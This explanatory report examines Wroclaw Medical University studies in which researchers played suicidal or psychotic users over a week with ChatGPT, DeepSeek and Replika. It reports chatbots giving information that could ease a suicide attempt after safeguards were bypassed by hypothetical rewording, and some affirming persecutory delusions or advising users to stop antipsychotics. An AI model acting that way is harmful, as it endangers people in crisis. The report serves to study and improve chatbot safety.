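# The Wroclaw Medical University finding that chatbots can give suicidal users both crisis lines and dangerous information

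## The finding in brief and the background needed to read it

On 26 November 2026 Wroclaw Medical University in Poland announced two studies of how ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Replika respond to users whose mental state worsens over a week. Researchers played the users, following prepared scenarios. Nauka w Polsce's *Badacze* (2026), based on the university's announcement, reports that in the suicide study the researchers got all three chatbots to give information that could have made an attempt easier. In six conversations ChatGPT gave both such information and contact details for crisis help. The other study took a similar approach to psychosis, with researchers playing users who heard voices or believed that their neighbours were plotting against them.

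Anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour in the United States and Canada, and can find crisis lines for many other countries through the directory Find A Helpline.

A crisis referral here means a reply that directs the user to a crisis line, an emergency service, a clinician or a trusted person. Facilitating information is information that could make a suicide attempt easier, given what the user has already said. A fact that would be harmless in a student's essay can be dangerous for someone who has spent five days describing a wish to die. The Wroclaw researchers considered this context when they judged replies. In their view, a hotline number alone does not make a reply safe, because safety depends on the whole reply and how it fits the conversation before it.

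### Suicidal ideation and its grades

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to a plan with intent. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) cites survey figures in which about 13.2 million adults in the United States, or 5.2%, reported serious thoughts of suicide. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* puts suicide deaths in the country at about 49,000 in 2023. So the great majority of people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide, and the hard part for a clinician is telling who is in danger and when.

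Clinicians often grade suicidal ideation with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a structured interview. According to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopted the scale's definitions of suicidal behaviour in 2011, and the Food and Drug Administration declared the scale the standard for clinical trials in 2012. Schools, hospitals and the military also use it. The five grades below follow PhenX Toolkit's *Classification of Suicidal Ideation and Suicidal Behavior*.

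| Grade | Name | What the person reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wish to be dead | Wishing to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up |
| 2 | Non-specific active suicidal thoughts | Thinking in general terms about ending one's life |
| 3 | Suicidal thoughts with methods | Having thought about a way, without intending to act |
| 4 | Suicidal intent | Having some intention of acting on the thoughts |
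| 5 | Suicidal intent with plan | Having worked out details, at least in part, with some intention of carrying them out |

The interviewer starts with the first two. On the full form, reproduced in County of Monterey's *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) Full Lifetime & Recent*, the interviewer skips to questions about behaviour if both answers are "no", and asks the remaining three if the second answer is "yes". A "yes" to either also leads to questions about the intensity of the thoughts. *Instruments to assess suicide risk*, a systematic review, lists these as how often the thoughts come, how long they last, whether the person can control them, what deters the person from acting and what the reasons for the thoughts are. One common cut-off, used in the Korean validation study *Assessment of acute and non-acute suicide crisis symptoms*, puts anyone at grade 4 or above in the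 high-risk group. The Wroclaw team had worked with the scale before. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, it wrote a series of messages that rose through the grades for a 2025 test of 29 mental-health apps.

A grade describes only one moment, though, and a person's state can change. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) stress in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that people move toward crisis and back toward stability, sometimes within one conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of chatbot users who drift into a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single identifiable tipping point.

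A high grade also predicts little about any one person. Elbarbary and colleagues note that methods relying on risk factors alone do only slightly better than chance. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A past attempt or self-injury is the most reliable warning sign, but most AI systems have no access to that history. A chatbot therefore has to reply safely to people whose grade it cannot determine, which is harder than detecting an explicit plan.

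### Why information matters in a crisis

A person begins to think about a way of dying between grades 2 and 3, and has started to work out the details by grade 5. Facilitating information can affect both steps, so clinicians worry about an answer that, read alone, contains only facts.

The worry draws on means restriction, an established idea in suicide prevention that involves making it harder for a person in crisis to reach the means of an attempt. Acute crises are often short, so a delay can outlast the worst of one. People in crisis are also often ambivalent. The Columbia form allows for this by counting an act as an attempt if the person had at least some wish to die. In the version that PhenX Toolkit reproduces, a note adds that intent "does not have to be 100%". If someone is undecided and the danger is brief, an obstacle can save a life even if the person could overcome it.

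Saltz and Leibowicz list restricting access to lethal means as an evidence-based approach to preventing suicide and as a factor that protects people even when other risks are present. It is also part of safety planning, which they distinguish from giving someone a crisis number. In safety planning, a clinician and a patient together write down the patient's warning signs, ways of coping, people to turn to, emergency contacts, and steps to put lethal means out of reach.

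Information about suicide methods is a step removed from physical access to them, but chatbots can make that information easier to get. A woman whom Euronews (2025) calls Amelia said she had never looked it up because it felt inaccessible, until she had ChatGPT on her phone and could get an immediate summary. She has since come under medical care, is doing better and no longer uses chatbots. One account cannot show how often this happens. The case for withholding such information rests on people who are undecided, because a little extra effort may delay them long enough for the crisis to pass. A determined person can still find the same facts elsewhere, and evidence about physical access does not show how many deaths withholding information would prevent.

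### What clinicians expect of a safe reply

Withholding information is only one part of a good reply. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) uses five criteria that it describes as the clinical baseline for answering high-risk content. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), an open-source safety test for chatbots, uses five criteria developed with practising clinicians and suicide-prevention experts. The two lists overlap a great deal.

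A safe reply begins by recognising the risk. Judd and colleagues say this means naming the danger the person has expressed, and they don't count vague sympathy followed by a helpline. Belli and colleagues want the chatbot to then ask whether the user is thinking about suicide and how immediate the risk is, since the answer determines what should follow. Research in clinical settings, summarised by Judd and colleagues, indicates that asking does not induce suicidal ideation, contrary to a common fear, and may reduce it. In the same research, interventions that address suicide directly have worked more consistently than those that avoid the subject.

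*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of VERA-MH, describes good guidance as offering specific crisis resources, encouraging professional care and human connection, and attending to whatever keeps the person from seeking help. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation, and that others do not know the lines exist. Petrova (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT pointed users to an outdated US hotline number. The Wroclaw team has therefore asked for correct local emergency numbers as a minimum standard. The best referral in human care is a warm handoff, where one provider personally connects the patient to the next. Among adolescents with depression and anxiety, it has worked significantly better than an electronic referral. Whether a chatbot can do anything comparable is an open question.

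Judd and colleagues use five criteria: recognition, empathy, encouragement to reach out, a concrete resource and an invitation to keep talking. None requires a chatbot to withhold information that could help someone attempt suicide, so a reply could meet all five and still contain something dangerous. They were measuring whether a chatbot withdraws from a person who discloses risk, and they treat help with an attempt as a separate hazard. A score for supportiveness is therefore weak evidence about the kind of failure the Wroclaw team reported. Belli and colleagues do cover dangerous information, under a criterion that includes not fuelling potentially harmful behaviour.

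Clinicians also disagree about what a chatbot should do after the referral. Pichowicz, a member of the Wroclaw team, told Science in Poland that it should say outright that it cannot help and that the person must seek professional help immediately. Judd and colleagues want the conversation kept open, because continued dialogue may weaken an impulse and a sudden withdrawal can feel like rejection to someone who has just disclosed something shameful. Saltz and Leibowicz also lean toward continuing, and warn that cutting off a person in crisis may itself do harm. All of them want the user to reach another person, but some users will not call anyone that night. Ending the conversation leaves those users alone, while continuing it gives the chatbot more chances to say something dangerous.

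### How a chatbot produces a reply, and where the safeguards sit

All three products run on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. To write a reply, the model processes the conversation so far and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Developers train the model further on examples and on ratings of its replies, which makes helpful and acceptable replies more likely. Marek Kotas, a physician and co-author of the Wroclaw studies, describes the result as a system that tries to predict which answer will most please the user or satisfy its maker's rules. The model's only information about the user's state comes from the current conversation and any notes that a memory feature carries over from earlier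 ones.

A safeguard is any training, filter or product feature meant to stop harmful replies or to route a user to help. Companies place safeguards at several points:

- **Training to refuse.** Developers fine-tune the model on sensitive requests and employ testers who try to provoke harmful replies, a practice known as red-teaming. A refusal comes out of the same word-by-word process as any other reply, so this training changes the odds of a harmful answer without ruling one out.
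- **Classifiers.** A separate program scans messages and sorts them into categories of risk. Meta's Llama Guard has a category for suicide and self-harm, for example, and outside developers who build on Meta's models can use it to block replies, or can leave it off.
- **Crisis banners.** The app displays a notice with a hotline or a link, which the language model does not write. In Anthropic's chatbot Claude, a classifier for suicide and self-harm triggers the banner.

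Companies back these up with written policies and staff who review flagged conversations. Saltz and Leibowicz found that every company they examined had at least one filter that responds to words or phrases in a single message. Danger that builds up across many ordinary-looking messages is harder to catch.

Belli and colleagues send messages through an application programming interface, a direct software connection to the model, and score only the text that comes back. This leaves out any human follow-up and pop-ups, such as a banner that someone using the app on a phone may see. Ignoring banners can make a product look less safe than it is, but counting them can make it look safer than it is, because a banner does not remove a harmful sentence underneath it.

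### The three chatbots

ChatGPT, made by the US company OpenAI, is a general-purpose chatbot, meaning one built for any task. OpenAI says that about 5% of the messages ChatGPT receives concern health, and that tens of millions of people ask it health questions every day. The company says its approach to users in distress is to respond with empathy and direct them to professional care.

DeepSeek is also a general-purpose chatbot, made by a Chinese company of the same name and free for individual users. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public policies of six AI developers. DeepSeek was the only developer for which they found no policy on how its chatbot should respond to suicidal language.

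Replika is a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend or partner. *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses* classes it as a social chatbot, separate from task-oriented assistants and mental health apps. Replika's users may be more vulnerable than most. Elbarbary and colleagues review a survey of 1,006 students who used it, 90% of whom were lonely.

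## The seven-day test of simulated suicidal users

The suicide study appeared in the *Journal of Affective Disorders* and the psychosis study in *Schizophrenia Research*. Nauka w Polsce's account of 27 November 2026 outlines the suicide study and gives its main counts but few details of its methods. The counts come from the university's press release, and the journal article may qualify them.

### How the week ran

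The researchers prepared three scenarios, each about a person with depression whose suicidal thoughts become more serious. They played these people in conversations with the chatbots on seven consecutive days. They began by describing emotional difficulties and symptoms of depression, then gave clearer signs of danger as the days passed, and eventually asked questions that could draw out dangerous information. They mainly wanted to know whether the chatbots' replies stayed safe as the person got worse, but also whether the chatbots could reply with empathy.

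In the main check, on the sixth day, the researchers tried to get past each chatbot's safeguards and obtain information that could facilitate suicide. They held nine of these conversations with each product. The safeguards failed in six of the nine with ChatGPT, seven with DeepSeek and eight with Replika. According to Kotas, presenting a dangerous question as hypothetical could be enough. ChatGPT gave contact details for crisis help in all nine conversations, including the six in which it gave the dangerous information.

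There are good reasons to run a test of this kind for as long as a week. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues for assessing the course of a conversation instead of its end point, and cites a widely reported 2023 session with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in which boundary-violating material emerged only late. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes an audit of 810 simulated conversations in which risk rose over time. Concerning behaviour often built up over many replies, so a tester who stopped after the first reply would have missed much of it.

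The Wroclaw test does not show that the five days of earlier conversation weakened the chatbots' safeguards. To show that, the researchers would have had to ask the same chatbots the sixth-day questions in a new conversation with no signs of depression, and Nauka w Polsce does not mention such a comparison. Five days of sympathetic talk may have made the chatbots more compliant, or the hypothetical framing might have worked just as well on the first day. In that second case, the earlier conversations would still matter, because they make the same answer more dangerous and because anyone who had read them carefully would have refused to give it.

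A long conversation history can even make a chatbot safer. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) examined how earlier conversation shapes replies to delusional beliefs. Short tests underestimated the danger of some systems and missed "context-activated gains" in others, which did better when they had more of the conversation. The findings may not apply to suicidal users, but they make it hard to guess how five days of prior conversation affected ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Replika.

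The published counts also cover only one day. Replies from the first five days could show when each chatbot began referring the user to help, and whether it did so before the danger was explicit. Replies from the seventh could show whether a chatbot that had given dangerous information returned to safer behaviour. A seven-day test can measure both, but Nauka w Polsce gives no figures for either.

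### What the public account leaves out

Nauka w Polsce's description of the test omits the model versions, conversation dates, language, memory settings and number of times the researchers repeated each scenario. It also leaves out who rated the replies and by what rule. Some of these gaps are minor, but others could change how the six-out-of-nine result should be interpreted.

OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT several times a year, and free and paying users may get different models. The conversations took place some time before the November announcement, but without a version number nobody can repeat the test on the same model or check whether a later one does better.

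If the researchers kept each week in one continuous chat, the model could process all the earlier disclosures before it answered on the sixth day. If they opened a new chat every morning, it had access to the earlier days only if they had left a memory feature on. A dangerous reply in a continuous chat means that the model answered despite having the user's whole decline in its input. In a new chat without memory, it means that the product had lost the context that made the question dangerous. ChatGPT gave crisis contacts in every sixth-day transcript, but this is only weak evidence that it had the earlier messages, because the sixth day's messages alone could have prompted them.

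A safeguard that works in English may work less well in Polish, and a helpline number is useful only if it is right for the user's country. Nauka w Polsce reports that a chatbot can give a correct number and dangerous information in the same conversation, so the failure it describes does not come from outdated contacts.

How persistently the researchers asked may matter more than any of this. Suppose a chatbot gives way to one risky question in five, with the same chance each time. A researcher who asks once will succeed in 20% of trials. One who asks five times in different words will succeed in about 67%, because the chance of five refusals is 0.8 to the fifth power, or roughly 33%. So a result close to six of nine could come from a chatbot that usually gives way at the first question, or from one that usually refuses but was asked repeatedly. The two would pose different risks to a user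 in crisis. Nauka w Polsce does not report the number of questions in each trial, which would help distinguish them.

Scoring also required someone to judge whether a given reply could make an attempt easier for that particular user, and reasonable clinicians will disagree about vague or partial answers. Researchers usually have two people rate each transcript separately and then report how often they agreed. With only nine transcripts, if a second rater had cleared one of ChatGPT's six failures, its failure rate would have dropped from 67% to 56%.

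*Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy*, a similarly small safety study from Hamburg, shows how useful a few sentences on method can be. Two licensed psychotherapists played the users, and two others rated the conversations. The testers held 12 conversations of about three minutes each with the system, six on suicidality and six on substance use. They worked from written test cases with both direct and indirect prompts, and each conversation had to include at least one prompt from each of six categories of question, starting with one chosen at random. A reader therefore knows roughly how much pressure the system faced and that the testers did not rate their own conversations. The Wroclaw paper may well contain the same details, since journals ask for them. Without those details alongside the counts of six, seven and eight out of nine, a reader can't tell how hard the test was.

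### One set of transcripts, two opposite scores

All nine ChatGPT transcripts contained crisis contacts, but six also contained dangerous information. How well ChatGPT did therefore depends on whether the scorer counts the crisis contacts, the dangerous information, or both.

| Scoring rule | ChatGPT's result on the sixth day |
|---|---|
| Pass if the conversation contains crisis contacts | 9 of 9 |
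| Pass if the conversation contains no facilitating information | 3 of 9 |
| Pass only if both conditions hold | 3 of 9 |
| One point for each condition, averaged | 12 of 18 points, or 67% |

The product gets a perfect score in the top row and fails two times in three in the second, though both counts are correct. The averaged score in the bottom row may be the most misleading of the four, because it gives half credit to a conversation in which a suicidal user received both a hotline number and dangerous information.

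ChatGPT gave crisis contacts in both the six unsafe conversations and the three safe ones. An auditor who searched its transcripts for a helpline number would have found one every time, so the search could not have shown which conversations were unsafe.

Counting referrals is still worth doing. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. By that standard, ChatGPT's nine out of nine is a real achievement. The second rule is also inadequate alone, because a chatbot that flatly refused to answer every message would pass all nine trials without ever telling the user where to find help. A sensible test needs both conditions and should report them separately, so that a strong result on one cannot hide a weak result on the other.

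The combined rule scores whole conversations, and Nauka w Polsce reports ChatGPT's results at that level, so it is unclear whether the crisis contacts and the dangerous information appeared in the same reply or several messages apart. If they shared a reply, the user had the contacts in view while reading the rest. If the dangerous information came ten messages after the contacts, the user may have scrolled well past them. Scoring each reply separately would also distinguish the two cases, because in the second case one reply would pass and the other would fail.

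The public account has no count of crisis contacts for DeepSeek or Replika, so it gives only an upper limit on how many trials each passed under the combined rule. That limit is two of nine for DeepSeek and one for Replika, the number of trials in which their safeguards held.

### How much nine trials can show

Nine trials is a small sample, so the confidence intervals below, calculated with the exact binomial method, show the uncertainty. For ChatGPT, the lower limit is the failure rate at which six or more failures in nine trials would have a 2.5% chance of happening. The upper limit is the rate at which six or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Failure rates between these limits are reasonably compatible with the researchers' results.

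| Chatbot | Trials in which safeguards failed | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6 of 9 | 67% | 30 to 93% |
| DeepSeek | 7 of 9 | 78% | 40 to 97% |
| Replika | 8 of 9 | 89% | 52 to 100% |

The intervals overlap almost completely, so the data don't support ranking the US general-purpose chatbot as safest and the companion chatbot as most dangerous. Fisher's exact test compares the two directly. ChatGPT and Replika had 18 trials between them, and their safeguards held in four, three with ChatGPT and one with Replika. If the two products were equally easy to get past, those four trials would split evenly between them about 42% of the time. The other 58% of the time, the split would be at least as uneven as three to one. That 58% is the test's p-value, usually written as 0.58, and researchers conventionally want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference established.

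With Replika at eight failures, ChatGPT would have needed three or fewer for the result to fall below that threshold. The observed difference, 67% against 89%, might still be real, but the team would have needed about 60 independent trials per product to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

ChatGPT gave crisis referrals in all nine trials, which is compatible with a true referral rate as low as 66%. Nine conversations are too few to tell whether it refers nearly every user in this situation or misses one in four or five.

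This arithmetic treats the nine trials as independent, but they probably weren't. There were three scenarios and nine trials, so the researchers probably ran each scenario three times with each chatbot. Repeating a scenario is useful because a chatbot can answer the same message differently on another run. But all three runs share the same fictional person, history and perhaps closing question. If one story gets past a safeguard, it may do so three times, and those three failures would be closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

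To estimate the loss, statisticians calculate an effective number of trials. With three runs per scenario, this is nine divided by one plus twice the correlation between runs. At a correlation of 0.5, the nine trials carry about as much information as four and a half independent ones. If runs of the same scenario always agree, they carry only as much as three. ChatGPT's six failures could then be two scenarios that failed every time and one that never did, and the 95% interval for two failures in three trials runs from about 9 to 99%. If the layout was three by three, DeepSeek and Replika must each have had at least one scenario with mixed results, because their totals of seven and eight are not multiples of three. The true intervals are therefore wider than those in the table, but calculating how much wider would require a count for each scenario.

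Nine conversations are enough to show that these failures were not freak events and that a safeguard can fail repeatedly under a particular kind of pressure. If ChatGPT's safeguards failed under this kind of pressure only 10% of the time, six or more failures in nine independent trials would happen about six times in 100,000. Even in the extreme case where the nine trials count as only three, the chance of two or more failures would be about 3%. The sample is still far too small to measure how often the safeguards fail, and it provides little evidence about people unlike those in the three scenarios.

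### Objections to the design

The researchers were trying to make the safeguards fail, and Nauka w Polsce describes the finding as the chatbots' susceptibility to having their safeguards bypassed. The numbers support little more than that. Most people who tell a chatbot that they feel hopeless aren't trying to bypass its safeguards, so six out of nine is not an estimate of the share of suicidal ChatGPT users who receive dangerous information.

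Deliberate pressure does not make the test unrealistic. Asking a question as a hypothetical takes no technical skill, and someone ashamed of suicidal thoughts has reasons to be indirect other than getting past a filter. InternetUA's *Провал захисту ШІ* (2026) reports a similar result from a test based on real behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the research organisation Transluce anonymised patterns of users' requests, which it used to build more realistic simulated conversations. Some chatbots still gave a hotline number and carried out a dangerous request in the same reply. The combination that the Wroclaw team found is therefore unlikely to be a product of its three scenarios, though the study's design cannot show how often real users encounter it.

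A second complaint is that the simulated users were not patients. A researcher playing a person with depression knows where the conversation is going, isn't frightened and won't give up from exhaustion. The scenarios also moved steadily toward danger, while real people often get better and worse again within a day. These differences could bias the result in either direction. Real users may drop a question after the first refusal, in which case the test makes the chatbots look worse than they are in ordinary use. But real users may also give much vaguer signs of danger than a scenario written by clinicians, and the test would then be too favorable, since a model that gives dangerous information after plain warnings is unlikely to be more careful after faint ones.

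Simulation is the only ethical way to run this test, because using real patients would mean trying to get dangerous information to people in a suicidal crisis. But the three scenarios were all about depression, so they represent few of the people who might be in such a crisis. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* created 30 user profiles by combining five psychological vulnerabilities, including depression, psychosis and mania, with six things a user might want from the conversation, such as reassurance or help with a risky action. A similar range would show whether the sixth-day failures depend on the kind of user. More profiles still wouldn't show whether a real user would act on the information. The Wroclaw test measured what the chatbots wrote, so any resulting harm has to be inferred from clinical knowledge.

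Chatbots keep changing, and some of the changes are improvements. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites tests with simulated teenagers in which chatbots responded much better than earlier versions to explicit statements about suicide. *Beyond Simulations* evaluates a mental-health chatbot called Ash alongside OpenAI's models. It used a benchmark in which the tester reframes a request for suicide or self-harm information over several messages, much as the Wroclaw researchers did. Models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored close to 100%.

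The near-perfect benchmark score is hard to reconcile with six failures in nine. The Wroclaw team may have tested an older model, or a free version with weaker protection. Their conversations lasted for days, while the benchmark uses a single dialogue, and they may have adapted their questions to the chatbot's replies, which a fixed benchmark cannot do. A published benchmark can also become easier over time if developers train their models on similar examples. The two groups of scorers may also have used different standards for failure. Each explanation would be easy to check with the model versions and the scoring rule. Without them, each result gives good reason to doubt how far the other applies. The current ChatGPT may not fail six times in nine, and the benchmark score may not show how it would handle a week-long conversation with a person whose condition is getting worse.

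Chatbots may get better at responding to explicit statements of risk and still give dangerous information a few messages later. The Wroclaw researchers got their results by rewording the question after the user had made the danger plain. The same youth review cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time to testers posing as a 13-year-old who was struggling with self-harm.

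The last objection is that anyone can find the same information elsewhere. Often they can, and the value of withholding it then rests on the earlier argument about delay and ambivalence. The seven-day design also bears on responsibility, because by the sixth day a chatbot with access to the earlier conversations has a detailed record of a person getting worse, which a search engine or library book typically lacks. The developer can build the chatbot to use that record when it answers the next question, so giving the information at that stage is a failure to act on a warning.

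The manner of delivery may matter as well. ChatGPT never encouraged Amelia, whose account Euronews published, to act on her suicidal thoughts, but the article describes it as a tool that could reflect and reinforce her anguish. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, fit its answers to what the user has disclosed, and keep the warm tone it used for five days of comfort. A person in crisis might plausibly take such an answer differently from a page of search results. The Wroclaw counts can't establish that. Doing so would require comparing how quickly a simulated user reaches dangerous information through chatbots and through ordinary search, and what else appears on the way.

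## The same team's tests of mental-health apps and of simulated psychosis

In the suicide study, ChatGPT always gave crisis contacts but could also give dangerous information. A year earlier, the same Wroclaw team had found that the crisis contacts themselves were the problem. Wojciech Pichowicz, Marek Kotas and Patryk Piotrowski tested 29 chatbots for a paper in *Scientific Reports* (2025), and most of those that suggested emergency care initially gave a number for the wrong country.

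### Twenty-nine chatbots and a rising series of messages

Of the 29 products, 24 were intended for mental health care and five were general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). All were publicly available, and Wroclaw Medical University describes them as popular. The selection therefore gives an idea of what someone looking for help might find, but it is not a random sample of such apps.

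The researchers sent each chatbot a series of messages based on the Columbia scale. In the first message, the user felt very depressed, which is below the scale's lowest grade of suicidal ideation. In the last, the user was about to attempt suicide, which is above the highest grade. The team checked whether each chatbot responded consistently and responsibly, gave the correct emergency number, recommended a specialist and made its limits clear.

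They then rated each chatbot adequate, marginal or inadequate. An adequate chatbot intervened properly, for instance by suggesting a crisis hotline or insisting that the user seek help at once. A marginal one fell short of that, but not in a way the researchers thought would worsen the risk. Anything worse was inadequate. No chatbot was adequate, 15 were marginal and 14 were inadequate. At least one responded with encouragement when the user stated an intention to act.

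No chatbot was rated adequate partly because the standard was demanding. A chatbot could recognise the danger, urge the user to get help and still miss the top category because it gave a wrong number or didn't state its limits clearly. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* summarises the same study more mildly, saying that most of the chatbots provided emergency resources but often got the details wrong. Jonathan Cantor, a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, told Scienceline that researchers are still working out how to do such evaluations. Emily Haroz of the Johns Hopkins Center for Suicide Prevention said the messages may not represent what real people write, though she thought the call for safeguards was relevant.

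Of the 29 chatbots, 23 suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave numbers for services in another country, mostly the United States. So at most five directed the user to the right local service at the first attempt. In Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk*, Pichowicz said that even after the researchers entered a country, only slightly more than half of the apps gave the correct number.

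A chatbot could stop giving wrong crisis line numbers without getting better at judging risk. If the user hasn't named a country and the app doesn't pass on the phone's location or region, the chatbot has to guess the country, and a model trained largely on American text will probably guess the United States. It could ask instead. Once the user has named a country, a wrong number is a factual mistake, which a developer could prevent by having the app look up the number in a verified list.

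But a chatbot that gives correct numbers could still give facilitating information, and the 2025 test would probably have missed that problem. The researchers sent the chatbots messages saying how bad things were, and nothing in the university's description suggests that they also asked for dangerous information.

### Advice given to users with simulated psychosis

People with psychosis lose touch with reality, often hearing or seeing things that are not there or holding fixed false beliefs (delusions). The simulated users in the team's 2026 psychosis study heard voices or believed that others were watching them, poisoning their food or plotting against them. According to Nauka w Polsce, the team thinks a safe reply should acknowledge the person's fear and suffering without confirming the belief.

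Some of the chatbots' replies instead treated the plot as real and suggested installing cameras, collecting evidence of the supposed persecution, confronting the neighbours and even withdrawing from other people. Someone who already reads meaning into chance events will find more of them in hours of camera footage. A confrontation could turn violent, and withdrawal cuts the person off from anyone who might notice that they are ill.

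The researchers recorded potentially harmful advice in 37% of the conversations with Replika, 21% of those with DeepSeek and none of those with ChatGPT. Nauka w Polsce does not give the number of conversations or the scoring rule. The sixth-day suicide check had nine conversations per chatbot, which could not produce either percentage. If Replika and DeepSeek had equal numbers of conversations, the smallest number per chatbot that fits both percentages is 19, with such advice in seven Replika conversations and four DeepSeek conversations. Nine runs of seven daily conversations would make 63 per chatbot, which also fits, with 23 and 13.

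ChatGPT gave no harmful advice, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether it had 19 or 63 conversations. If the conversations were independent, the 95% interval for its true rate of harmful advice would extend to about 18% with 19 conversations and about 6% with 63. Fisher's exact test comparing ChatGPT with DeepSeek gives a p-value of about 0.1 if each had 19 conversations, which would leave the difference unproven, but about 0.0001 if each had 63. The difference between DeepSeek and Replika would not be statistically significant in either case. As in the suicide study, conversations shared scenarios, so all these figures somewhat understate the uncertainty.

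The most alarming advice came from DeepSeek and Replika, which in some conversations suggested that the user stop taking prescribed antipsychotics, the main drugs for psychosis. These drugs reduce hallucinations and delusions, and for many people continued treatment helps keep the symptoms from returning. Stopping suddenly raises the risk of a relapse, which may come only weeks or months later, so a person who feels well after a few days without the drug may conclude that the chatbot was right. Doctors sometimes end treatment, but they usually lower the dose gradually and watch for returning symptoms. The simulated delusions add to the danger, because someone who believes that others are poisoning their food may easily come to suspect the tablets too.

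A few published cases involve real patients whose chatbot use overlapped with treatment:

- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice.
- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who improved little after six weeks on an antipsychotic. His parents noticed growing secrecy, and he had begun spending most evenings alone with an AI system.
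- *You’re Not Crazy* describes a woman whose delusions cleared completely on an antipsychotic. After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the drug and restarted an antidepressant and a stimulant. She also went back to long conversations with ChatGPT, and the delusions returned.

A single case history like the woman's can establish little about causes. Her medicines and her chatbot use changed at around the same time, and it was her doctor who stopped the antipsychotic. Shah and Morrin's patient is the closest match to the Wroclaw finding, because his chatbot contradicted what doctors had told him.

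### ChatGPT's clean record beside other tests

Other researchers have found serious faults in ChatGPT's replies to psychotic messages. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2025) wrote 79 control messages and 79 messages expressing psychotic symptoms, basing the latter on a structured interview that clinicians use to identify people at risk of psychosis. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), which covers the version published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, the controls were neutral messages of similar length and language. On 28 and 29 August 2025, the team sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto (then the default for paying users), the older GPT-4o and the free version. Clinicians rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate,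 somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced them.

Every version's replies were rated worse when the messages were psychotic. Reports of the study give the free version's odds ratio as both 26 and 43 because the team ran two analyses. One combined all three versions and gave an odds ratio of about 26. The other analysed each version separately and gave 43 for the free version, 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5 Auto. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 18 to 113 for the free version's 43.

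Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 26 does not mean that a poor rating was 26 times as likely. If, for illustration, 5% of replies to control messages fell short of fully appropriate, an odds ratio of 26 would put the share for psychotic messages at about 58%, and a ratio of 9 would put it at about 32%. Those shares are about 12 and 6 times the control rate, which is still a very large gap.

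These results are compatible with ChatGPT's score of zero in the Wroclaw study, because the two teams counted different things. The Wroclaw figure covers harmful advice. Psychiatric News Alert lists four elements of an appropriate reply to psychosis: recognising it, not reinforcing it, conveying urgency and offering resources. A chatbot could avoid telling anyone to confront a neighbour or stop taking a medicine and still fail on all four, for example by cheerfully answering a delusional question as if it were ordinary.

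The choice of symptoms may also have helped ChatGPT. In an exploratory analysis, Shen and colleagues found that messages expressing grandiosity (a belief in one's own special powers or importance) or disorganised communication were more likely to get inappropriate replies than messages expressing delusions. The symptoms reported for the Wroclaw scenarios are hearing voices and beliefs about persecution, so the tests may not have included the kinds of message ChatGPT handles worst.

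Shen and colleagues sent single messages, while the Wroclaw team followed each user for a week. A separate Polish group, led from the IDEAS Research Institute, simulated a month in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026). In November and December 2025, the group sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each simulated day. The user starts out stressed, isolated and short of sleep, asking ordinary questions about online privacy. He gradually becomes convinced that algorithms are manipulating everyone around him, including his friends and family. According to Nauka w Polsce's *Badanie* (2026), he draws the chatbot into the delusion from the third week, asking whether it is sending him hidden signals. On the last day he proposes an alliance to expose the conspiracy.

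Four trained psychology students rated each of the 449 replies. One reply is missing because Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on the last day. The main score measured how the model interpreted the user's state, from taking every question at face value to consistently describing the situation as a mental health problem, which the researchers call clinical framing. They also recorded when a model advised the user to spend less time with chatbots or stop talking to it.

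| Model | First day of clinical framing | Start of stable clinical framing | Days with advice to step away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 28 |
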